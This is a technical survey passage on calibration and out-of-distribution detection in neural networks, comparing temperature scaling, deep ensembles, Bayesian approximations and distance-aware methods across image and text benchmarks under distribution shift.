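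Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior for distribution shift that partly succeeded. It gives the first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma_x + \epsilon I$, where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of the training inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Weights along directions that never varied in training then stay near zero. With this prior, the Bayesian average became competitive with deep ensembles on several shifts, whereas switching to heavy-tailed priors had not helped. It still did worse than a single ordinary network on images with altered contrast. The prior also hinders detection, because a network that ignores those directions will not become more uncertain when an input changes along them.

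A more direct approach is to specify the prior over functions and then find a prior over weights that reproduces it. One such method, the ridgelet prior, can make a network's prior approximate a chosen Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning point out that it does so only on a set of inputs fixed in advance, and in their example with 3,000 hidden units the approximation failed outside that set. To control uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, the designer would have to include them in the set, which is close to training the network on examples of the inputs it is supposed to detect.

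Good prior knowledge can justify confidence away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning fitted a sine wave once with an RBF kernel and once with a periodic kernel, which assumes a repeating pattern. The periodic kernel had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029, with large variation between runs), and its uncertainty stayed low far beyond the observed range. This low uncertainty is sensible if the pattern does repeat, but it makes the uncertainty useless for telling whether an input lies outside the training range.

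## Are the probabilities calibrated?

Researchers can test calibration on any labelled data, including shifted data. If averaging works as its proponents expect, an ensemble should stay calibrated as inputs change. A single distance-aware network should also stay calibrated. Sceptics think that a closer approximation to the posterior does not necessarily give better probabilities.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

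Modern networks are often overconfident even on ordinary test data. In 2005 Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems, but in 2017 Guo and colleagues found that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network with a 1990s design, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its ECE was 0.165.

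In experiments by Guo and colleagues, expected calibration error (ECE) rose with depth and width, with batch normalisation and with weaker weight decay. They suggest a mechanism for the overconfidence but do not claim to have proved its cause. Once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can reduce the loss further only by raising confidence. Raising the probability of a correct label from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.010, and a larger network has more capacity to do this for every example.

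Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The weights stay fixed, and the temperature $T$ is chosen to minimise NLL on a held-out validation set, which takes a fraction of a second. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a confidence of 0.87, and a temperature of 2 reduces it to 0.67. The order of the logits does not change, so the accuracy stays the same.

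| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-32 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| News articles, 20 topics | Deep averaging network | 0.080 | 0.041 |

More flexible corrections did no better. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate scale for each class, the scales came out nearly equal. A full matrix that mixed the logits overfitted the validation set and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.255. Most of the miscalibration was therefore general overconfidence that a single scale could correct.

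The scaled ResNet-110 sets a high standard for Bayesian methods on familiar inputs. The deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about the same ECE, 0.007, though the two studies used different networks. If calibration on familiar inputs were the only aim, there would be little reason to train several networks.

### Why one temperature fails under shift

Temperature scaling assumes that future inputs will resemble the validation set. Suppose that a two-class network's logits typically differ by 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98, but the network is right only 88% of the time. A temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 0.88. Blurred images then reduce the difference to 3 and the accuracy to 65%. At the same temperature, the confidence is 0.82, so the network is overconfident by 0.17. The right temperature would now be about 4.8, but finding it requires labelled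 blurred images.

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested the calibration of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by distorting the test images in 16 ways, each at five intensities. For temperature scaling, they fitted the temperature on undistorted images. They averaged 128 passes for dropout and used ten networks per ensemble. The table gives the ECE across the 80 distortions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
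|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling helped throughout, but the ECE of the scaled networks rose steeply as the distortions became stronger. The calibration of ensembles worsened least. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, whereas averaging the networks' predictions lowers confidence most where they disagree. As in the original ensemble experiments, most of the benefit came from the first five networks.

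Ovadia and colleagues also doubled the number of filters in the single network, but this improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong shift. The ensemble's advantage here therefore didn't come from size alone. Abe and colleagues later matched an ensemble with a single wider network, but only by finding one that was about as accurate as the ensemble.

Applying dropout only to the last layer helped little or not at all on CIFAR-10. Using a variational Gaussian process as the last layer worked no better than the other last-layer methods. These results predate SNGP, but they are a reason for caution about any method that leaves the hidden layers fixed. The uncertainty estimates of such a method depend on features that the distortion may already have degraded.

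The ranking did not hold on every kind of data. On records of online advertisements, where the shift replaced category values at random, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, compared with 0.100 for ensembles and 0.085 for dropout. On handwritten digits, variational inference was the most robust method despite having the lowest accuracy, but Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet.

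### Shifts from real applications

Artificial blur and noise may not represent the shifts that a deployed system meets. Seligmann and colleagues therefore used six datasets from WILDS, a collection in which the shifts come from real applications. Three are image classification tasks:

- iWildCam contains photographs of 182 animal species, with test images from new camera locations.
- FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, with test images from different years.
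- RxRx1 contains images of cells that received one of 1,139 genetic treatments, with test images from new experimental batches.

In PovertyMap, a regression task, the model estimates wealth in African regions from satellite images. The two text tasks are detecting toxic comments (CivilComments) and predicting the star ratings that new reviewers give (Amazon).

Earlier studies mostly compared ensembles of ordinary networks with single Bayesian ones. Seligmann and colleagues also built ensembles out of nearly every Bayesian method they tested, to separate the effect of averaging from the effect of the method. The table shows the signed ECE under shift, where negative values mean overconfidence. For CivilComments, the value is for the group of comments on which the model was least accurate.

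| Method | iWildCam | FMoW | RxRx1 | Amazon | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.140 | −0.353 | −0.262 | −0.067 | −0.353 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.138 | −0.349 | −0.288 | −0.019 | −0.417 |
| SNGP | −0.160 | −0.179 | −0.273 | −0.053 | −0.388 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.015 | −0.128 | −0.061 | −0.058 | −0.349 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | −0.008 | −0.122 | −0.073 | −0.012 | −0.412 |

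On the three image tasks, ordinary ensembles removed between 64% and 89% of the overconfidence. They were also more accurate, with 75.2% against 70.8% on iWildCam. Dropout alone left overconfidence almost unchanged on two of these tasks and increased it on the third, but an ensemble of dropout networks did about as well as an ordinary one. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging separately trained networks.

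A model can be less overconfident than another and still be poorly calibrated. In the region of the world where the FMoW ensemble was least accurate, it was right 34% of the time, but its average confidence was 61%.

SNGP did much worse here than in the experiments that introduced it. It was more overconfident than a single network on iWildCam and RxRx1. On FMoW it was less overconfident, but its accuracy fell from 51.8% to 41.2%. Distance awareness did not reliably protect against these shifts, at least as Seligmann and colleagues implemented it.

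For PovertyMap, they replaced the ECE with a comparison between the confidence level of the predicted intervals and the share of true values that fell inside them. Averaged over confidence levels, that share was too low by 0.382 for a single network, 0.357 for SNGP and 0.283 for an ensemble. Part of the shortfall arose because all methods assumed label noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single network learned this value in training, but its typical error on the shifted test data was about 0.52. An ensemble could widen the intervals only through disagreement among its members.

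### When averaging goes too far

Averaging the members' predictions lowers confidence whether or not the members were overconfident. Suppose two networks classify images into two equally common classes. Each has a confidence of 0.8 on every image and is right 80% of the time, so both are perfectly calibrated, and their errors are independent. They agree on 68% of the images, where the average has a confidence of 0.8 but is right 94% of the time. They disagree on the other 32%, where the average is 0.5 for each class. Overall, the average is right 80% of the time with a mean confidence of 0.70, so it is underconfident by 0.10.

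Seligmann and colleagues found this pattern on CIFAR-10. One of their methods, stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian (SWAG), records the weights at many points late in training and fits a Gaussian to them. The table compares results on clean images and on images with the strongest level of corruption. The last row uses the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples from Izmailov and colleagues.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Signed ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Signed ECE, corrupted |
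|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 92.5% | −0.045 | 68.9% | −0.217 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | +0.007 | 62.9% | −0.141 |
| SNGP | 91.7% | +0.076 | 65.7% | −0.017 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | +0.042 | 69.6% | −0.012 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | +0.003 | 73.3% | −0.075 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1% | +0.031 | 66.6% | −0.069 |
| Ensemble of SWAG networks | 94.0% | +0.099 | 72.8% | +0.082 |
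| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 90.3% | +0.068 | 59.2% | −0.054 |

The members of an ordinary ensemble are overconfident, so averaging their predictions brings the signed calibration error close to zero on clean images. SWAG was already underconfident, and averaging more than doubled its error. On iWildCam, ensembling networks with Laplace approximations moved the signed error from −0.052 (overconfident) to +0.046 (underconfident).

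SNGP's signed ECE on corrupted images was close to zero (−0.017) because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out; its unsigned ECE was 0.084. Its underconfidence on clean images may be partly due to how it was tuned. Seligmann and colleagues took the strength of the variance correction from earlier work without adjusting it, whereas Liu and colleagues chose the amplitude of their Gaussian process on held-out data.

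Better inference with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave better calibration than the single network on corrupted images, but not on clean ones. On clean images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was underconfident, and its calibration error was larger than that of the single network, which was overconfident. On corrupted images, its accuracy was about 31 percentage points lower and its average confidence about 19 points lower, while the single network's confidence fell by only about 6 points. Because its confidence fell further and had started out too low, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo ended up only slightly overconfident and much better calibrated than the single network.

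Seligmann and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between each method's predictions and those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two predictions assign to the same set of classes. On clean images, the average distance was 0.107 for the SWAG ensemble and 0.144 for the deep ensemble, yet the deep ensemble was far better calibrated. This supports the sceptical claim that a closer approximation does not always give better probabilities, though these Monte Carlo samples may not represent the whole posterior.

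### Fine-tuned language models

The benefit of ensembles almost disappeared on the text tasks, where Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of the BERT language model. An ensemble changed the signed ECE from −0.067 to −0.058 on Amazon reviews and from −0.353 to −0.349 on the worst group of CivilComments. The ensembles' predictions were not noticeably more accurate either.

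Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the CivilComments networks end up near the same solution because they all start from the same pretrained weights. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the iWildCam networks also shared pretrained weights and started with different weights only in the last layer, yet averaging them worked well. Training length does not explain it either, since the iWildCam networks had 97,000 weight updates, compared with 84,000 for the CivilComments networks. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that the task and architecture are the most likely causes, and say the failure may be specific to DistilBERT.

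Other Bayesian methods improved one result but worsened another. Variational inference on the last layer raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 65.5% to 69.5%, but more than doubled the overconfidence, moving the signed ECE from −0.067 to −0.154. A Laplace approximation of the last layer left the signed ECE at −0.067. SWAG nearly halved the overconfidence on the worst group of CivilComments, from −0.353 to −0.184. Over all comments, however, it moved the signed ECE from a nearly perfect −0.012 to an underconfident +0.152, because it reduced confidence generally, including on comments where high confidence was justified.

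On CivilComments, the single network was almost perfectly calibrated over all comments, but in the worst group it was right 42% of the time with a confidence of about 77%. Choosing the group by its low accuracy exaggerates the gap, but a moderator who relied on the overall ECE would still miss it. DistilBERT is far smaller than the large language models now in use, so these figures are weak evidence about them.

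### Can a single network keep up?

More recent work is more favorable to single networks. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as new X-ray equipment, different tissue stains and photographs from other places. They compared ordinary ensembles with many ways of recalibrating one network, but did not test Bayesian training methods.

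Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large image models pretrained on broad data) were consistently much better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both ordinary and shifted data. For a single network, the most effective further step was to add a small number of unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the data used for recalibration. This worked with every recalibration method tested, including temperature scaling. Newer methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily significantly better than simpler ones.

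The improvement under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary data. A correction that lowers a network's confidence everywhere will improve calibration where the network was overconfident but worsen it where the network was already calibrated. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, describes a similar conflict in Bayesian neural networks between calibration on familiar data and low confidence on unfamiliar data. Huang proposes letting the network abstain on inputs where it is likely to be poorly calibrated.

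Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles still improved calibration on both kinds of data, whatever the recalibration method, and that ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Ensembles can therefore help even when their members are fine-tuned from pretrained weights, despite the problem with DistilBERT.

Under shift, recalibrating each member before averaging worked better than averaging first and then recalibrating. This is probably because averaging calibrated members leaves the ensemble somewhat underconfident on ordinary data, as in the example of two networks above, which offsets part of the overconfidence that shift introduces. Recalibrating the finished ensemble on ordinary data removes that underconfidence. Adding unrelated images to the recalibration data helped single networks, but for ensembles it worsened the trade-off between calibration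 on ordinary data and on shifted data.

The best remedy for distribution shift is sometimes unrelated to how a model estimates uncertainty. On Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images, Seligmann and colleagues traced much of the loss in performance under shift to batch normalisation, which rescales features using averages stored during training. Using the averages of each test batch instead eliminated the performance gap between familiar and shifted images. An ensemble or a better posterior would have addressed the effects of this problem but not its cause.

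### Why rankings are fragile

Most of these comparisons used thousands of training examples. With fewer, the ranking of the methods can depend on the number of examples. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on five regression datasets, using between 30 and 500 training examples. For each size, they drew 50 random training sets, trained every method on each and tested it on a fixed test set.

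Their main measure was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the true value is at most $z$, and the true value turns out to be $y$, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\big)^2\, dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a prediction of a single value with no spread the score is simply the absolute error. CRPS is a proper scoring rule, so like NLL it reflects both accuracy and calibration, but it punishes extreme overconfidence less. Suppose that a model predicts 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true value is 2. The CRPS is 1.94 and the NLL is 199. With a standard deviation of 1, they are 1.45 and 2.9. A few such errors can dominate an average NLL, which is why CRPS varied much less from one small training set to another.

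Zhan and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the scores to estimate the probability that dropout has a better average CRPS than an ensemble:

| Data | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Strength of concrete | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
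| Resistance of yachts | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

On the energy data, the probability that dropout had a better average CRPS than the ensemble fell from 1.000 at 50 examples to 0.019 at 200. These probabilities don't measure the size of the difference. At 50 examples, dropout's CRPS was 0.139 and the ensemble's was 0.164. At 200 they were 0.095 and 0.090, so the ensemble's lead was small. A single new experiment could also find a different winner, even when it is nearly certain which average is better. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, Zhan and colleagues put the chance of finding the same winner at 72%.

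On the energy data, dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble at both sample sizes. With 50 examples, dropout's 90% intervals contained 80% of the true values and the ensemble's contained 66%. With 200, the figures were 92% and 81%. The ensemble still overtook dropout on CRPS because that score also rewards accurate predictions and narrow intervals.

Ensembles had poor coverage in this study, in contrast to their success on images. The single networks had learned to predict almost no label noise, and their 90% intervals on the energy data contained at most 2% of the true values. If the ensemble's members also predicted almost no noise, only disagreement among them could have widened the ensemble's intervals much. The poor coverage may therefore be due more to overfitted noise estimates than to averaging.

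A method can also score well on coverage because its intervals are too wide to be useful. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification*, which compares the two approaches for predicting the energies of titanium dioxide structures, therefore measures sharpness, the average predicted standard deviation, alongside calibration. It also varies the amount of training data, using 6,330 structures and then 1,265. But the two approaches have different training objectives. The ensemble's members minimise squared error, so its uncertainty comes only from their disagreement, while the Bayesian networks maximise a bound on the probability of the data.

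The unstable ranking of Zhan and colleagues' six methods on the concrete data may reflect distribution shift as well as a shortage of data. One of the methods, conformal prediction, sets the width of its intervals from errors on held-out examples. If training and test examples come from the same source, its 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the true values at any sample size. On the concrete data, coverage fell from 93% with 30 examples to 59% with 500, which suggests that the fixed test set differed from the training data.

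## Does the uncertainty pick out unfamiliar inputs?

A network's uncertainty can pick out images that belong to none of the known classes only if it is higher for them than for familiar images. If averaging is what improves detection, a deep ensemble should detect such images better than one network does. If distance awareness is enough, SNGP should do the same with a single network. On the sceptical view, any gain depends on the architecture and the data, and a better posterior may not improve detection.

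### A benchmark on ImageNet

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared 23 methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with each method and repeated this three times. The ensemble had ten members, and dropout used 100 passes. They scored each method with the measure of epistemic uncertainty that its inventors proposed. For the ensemble, dropout, SNGP and the Laplace approximation, they used mutual information.

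The near images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far images come from iNaturalist and Textures. The last column is for a different task, deciding when to abstain. The system discards the inputs with the highest uncertainty, and the column gives its average accuracy on the remaining inputs as the discarded share rises from none to nearly all.

| Method | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | Accuracy with abstention |
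|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.927 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.914 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.921 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.935 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.916 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.928 |

Averaging over separate networks helped mainly with far images. Out of 1,000 pairs of one familiar and one far image, the ensemble ranked about 41 more pairs correctly than the single network. For near images, the gain was 6 pairs.

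The ensemble may have been at a disadvantage because all ten members started from the same pretrained weights and could differ only through the randomness of further training. On CIFAR-10, where the members started from separate random weights, the near AUROC rose from 0.872 for one network to 0.901 for the ensemble, and the far AUROC rose from 0.912 to 0.928. The network and the data were also different, so separate starts may not fully explain the improvement on CIFAR-10.

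The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble on ImageNet with only one trained network. Training a single model took roughly 3 hours, compared with about 25 for an ensemble. On CIFAR-10, however, the Laplace approximation did slightly worse than the single network, scoring 0.868 on near images and 0.901 on far ones, and dropout did worse still. Of the Bayesian methods in the table, only the ensemble beat the single network on both kinds of image in both settings.

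The results for distance awareness are poor. SNGP did worse than the single network on both near and far images, and again on CIFAR-10. Its low accuracy with abstention suggests that it also classified less well, so part of the problem may come from converting a pretrained network to SNGP with only 20 passes through the data. DDU, which scores an image by how common its hidden features are, did better than the single network on far images but much worse on near ones. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the ensemble (0.899 and 0.935).

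Temperature scaling makes it harder to attribute these gains to the posterior. It has no posterior, yet it had the highest near AUROC in the table and achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on far images. A temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence only when there are more than two classes. For example, if one image has logits of 2, 1 and −9 and another has logits of 2, 0.2 and 0.2, their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.62 and 0.55, so the second image now ranks as more likely to be unfamiliar.

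The single network was hard to beat at abstention. The familiar images that a network gets wrong tend to lie near a boundary between classes, and its ordinary confidence already measures how near they are. The Laplace approximation did very well on far images but was worse than the single network at abstention.

### Detectors that need no posterior

Many detectors use one ordinary network and no distribution over its weights. The oldest of the common ones flags an input when its maximum softmax probability is low. The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

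$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

An input with logits of 10 and 5 gets a confidence of 0.993, and so does one with logits of 5 and 0. Their energy scores are about −10 and −5, and the second input's higher energy marks it as less familiar.

Feature-distance detectors look at the last hidden layer instead. The Mahalanobis method computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and scores an input by its distance from the nearest class:

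$$s(x) = \min_c\, \big(h(x) - \mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(h(x) - \mu_c\big)$$

Dividing by the covariance gives more weight to deviations in directions where training features vary little. DDU is a similar method that adds spectral normalisation. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples.

These detectors can beat Bayesian scores by a wide margin on a favourable pair of datasets, as feature distance did on house numbers in the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo study. The advantage does not reliably carry over to other pairs, as DDU's results on images similar to ImageNet's show.

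*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), an earlier ImageNet benchmark, found the same fragility. It used corrupted photographs as the unfamiliar inputs, so it was really a test of distribution shift. The Mahalanobis method came first at the corruption level used to tune it but lost its advantage at the next level. DDU came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. On abstention, most methods scored within 0.03 of one another.

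Results on the same benchmark cast doubt on disagreement as a separate signal. For all twelve methods that output a distribution over predictions, the epistemic and aleatoric parts of the uncertainty had a rank correlation of at least 0.78, so mutual information ranks images in much the same order as the ordinary ambiguity it is supposed to exclude. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate, using a related decomposition, that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. Scores based on disagreement were often not the best choice for detection.

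### Far outside the training data

Photographs cannot test a network very far from its training data, because pixel values are bounded. The synthetic study by Grefsrud and colleagues tests networks at such distances, using two classes of points in a plane. Both classes surround the origin and differ only in how far from it their points tend to lie, so the true class probabilities are known everywhere. Most training points lie within a radius of 30. One set of test points lies at radii between 80 and 120, and another between 700 and 1,000.

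Although all six methods were fairly well calibrated on familiar points, ReLU ensembles and dropout networks gave one class a probability of almost 1 on both distant sets, with almost no spread between their members or passes. The theorem on ReLU networks predicts such extreme probabilities, and averaging leaves them extreme when every member predicts the same class. The Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 on those sets, with high uncertainty.

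The one exception was an ensemble trained on 5,000 points from one dataset. Its members' predictions did differ far from the familiar data, but its uncertainty was extremely noisy. Other settings of the ReLU networks sometimes gave less extreme probabilities, mostly when the network had also failed to learn the familiar data. Switching to tanh units sometimes made ensembles more uncertain far from the familiar data without reducing accuracy, but not consistently across datasets or training sizes.

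The Gaussian process also had failures. When Grefsrud and colleagues gave both classes the same distribution, so that the right probability was 0.5 everywhere, it correctly predicted about 0.5. But as data accumulated, its fitted output variance shrank towards zero, and so did its uncertainty at every point, whether near the data or far from it. It was also too cautious in the sparse outer region of one dataset, where its probabilities were too close to 0.5 while the networks' almost matched the true frequencies.

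### With few training examples

Epistemic uncertainty should matter most when data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) tested this with at most 5,000 training images. Its Bayesian networks had an independent Gaussian for each weight and averaged over 500 samples. Each out-of-distribution score was compared with its counterpart from one ordinary network.

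The table gives the average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets. The handwritten-digit networks were trained from scratch on 1,000 images. The CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and were trained on 5,000 images. For the Bayesian versions of the last three scores, Raina and Schmah first averaged the logits over the samples.

| Score | Digits, ordinary | Digits, Bayesian | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Bayesian |
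|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | – | 0.904 | – | 0.687 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.733 | 0.918 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Largest logit | 0.504 | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.854 | 0.865 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| The same, adjusted for class | 0.870 | 0.938 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

The Bayesian network has a large advantage on digits. At the cut-off that catches 95% of unfamiliar images, entropy wrongly flagged 74% of familiar digits with the ordinary network and 30% with the Bayesian one. The advantage nearly disappears with pretrained weights, and for plain neighbour distance the ordinary network does better.

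Some of the gain on digits may come from better classification. With 1,000 training images, the Bayesian network was 95.2% accurate and the ordinary one 88.3%. The prior may have helped by limiting overfitting, which a well-regularised single network could perhaps do too. But accuracy doesn't explain all of the gain, because with 5,000 digits the two networks' accuracies were within one percentage point of each other, and entropy still had an average AUROC of 0.956 for the Bayesian network and 0.794 for the ordinary one. The study did not include a deep ensemble, so it cannot show whether a posterior over the weights does better than a few separately trained networks.

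Mutual information did poorly on CIFAR-10. Its AUROC on photographs of textures was 0.564, close to guessing, while the entropy of the same averaged predictions reached 0.969. Mutual information isolates the disagreement between predictions, and doing so lost most of the useful signal here. Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior, which they think represents too little of the uncertainty about the weights.

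### What a high AUROC hides

An AUROC depends on the pair of datasets as much as on the method. The ImageNet ensemble tested by Hofman and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO, which average to the 0.783 in the table above. It did better on NINCO, a "near" set, than on either "far" set (0.825 for Textures and 0.815 for iNaturalist). Easy pairs are common in small-scale work. A Bayesian network trained on 1,000 digits separated them from characters of other alphabets with an AUROC of 0.9997, but the same detection score had an AUROC of only 0.911 on Japanese characters.

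The choice of score can matter more than the choice of method. Hofman and colleagues kept the same ten ensemble members and changed only how they calculated the score from the outputs. For each class, they recorded the lowest and highest probability that any member gave. Their score was the difference between the largest and smallest entropy among all distributions within those ranges. This raised the near AUROC from 0.783 to 0.800, a bigger improvement than the ensemble had brought over a single network.

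A poor choice of uncertainty score can also make a method fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. One alternative score takes the probability each member assigns to its own top class, subtracts the probability it assigns to the ensemble's top class, and averages the difference over members. This score is zero whenever all members have the same top class, as they do for most inputs, familiar or not. Switching to it lowered SNGP's AUROC on textures from 0.752 to 0.475, slightly worse than guessing, although the network and its posterior were unchanged.

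AUROC also averages over every possible cut-off, most of which would not be used in practice. Suppose the uncertainty scores of familiar images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of unfamiliar images follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2.33. The AUROC is then 0.95, but a cut-off low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar images (2.33 − 1.645 ≈ 0.68) also flags 25% of the familiar ones.

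Suppose the detector processes 10,000 images, 100 of them unfamiliar. It catches 95 of those but also flags about 2,450 familiar images, so only one flagged image in 27 is unfamiliar. If the curves had the same shape but the AUROC were 0.82, as it is for the ensemble on far images, catching 95% of unfamiliar images would mean flagging 64% of familiar ones.

AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection can rank detectors differently. On house numbers in the study by Raina and Schmah, the largest averaged logit had a higher AUROC than the class-adjusted neighbour distance (0.930 against 0.922), but it also had a higher false-alarm rate (27.7% against 24.9%). The meaning of the 95% also varies between papers. In some, including this study, it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector must catch. In others, it is the share of familiar inputs that the detector must accept, and the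 errors counted are the unfamiliar inputs it misses.

### Do these detectors answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that maximum softmax probability, energy and similar scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 ImageNet models, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images. The paper argues that better scores will not fix this, because a classifier's uncertainty indicates whether it is unsure which known label to assign, while detection requires knowing whether the input came from a different distribution than the training data.

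Uncertainty can be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so high uncertainty about the label is appropriate even though the image is familiar. When the paper compared only these photographs with images from new classes, the uncertainty scores had an AUROC of around 0.6. The scores did not separate images of stripes from familiar images at all, because the networks classified the stripes with ordinary confidence.

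Methods based on feature distance can also miss unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks doesn't have to learn the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. When dogs were the unfamiliar inputs, the Mahalanobis method had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

To estimate how much information the features lack, the paper trained a linear "oracle" to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using examples of both, which no real detector has. Even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC fell more than 0.05 short of perfect for images from classes similar to ImageNet's. The paper calls this shortfall irreducible for any method that relies on those features, which is slightly too strong, since a non-linear oracle might do better. An ensemble whose members have learned different features could also exceed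 the limit of any single member.

Most practical detectors performed well below the oracle because they had no information about which features to use. Keeping only the most useful directions for a given unfamiliar dataset raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one dataset made detection worse on others.

The paper's objection to Bayesian methods is that, with unlimited familiar data, the posterior collapses onto one setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. It supports this with an experiment that used a Laplace approximation over the last layer of a network classifying aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it did little better than an ordinary network.

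This reasoning works for a last layer on fixed features if the training data vary in every direction of those features. It does not cover weights that the data never constrain, such as those attached to the always-black border pixels of digit images. More data of the same kind will not remove the disagreement these weights can cause.

The results from small training sets support half of the claim. For digits, the Bayesian network's lead in AUROC, with entropy as the score, shrank from 0.39 with 500 training images to 0.19 with 1,000 and 0.16 with 5,000. But its own detection improved with more data, as its AUROC rose from 0.858 to 0.956 over the same range. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the ensemble still had a useful lead over a single network on far images, but almost none on near ones.

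According to the paper, showing the network some unfamiliar inputs during training only partly solves the problem. One network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network to assign equal probability to every class when shown a collection of unrelated images. It improved detection of most new classes in a CIFAR-10 test but cut accuracy on shifted images of the known classes by more than 10%.

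That loss points to a conflict between handling changed inputs well and flagging them. A network that works well with a new camera or at a different hospital should be insensitive to the change, so its uncertainty cannot also signal that change. The paper therefore advises practitioners to decide first which of the two they want.

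## Updating by reweighting sampled networks

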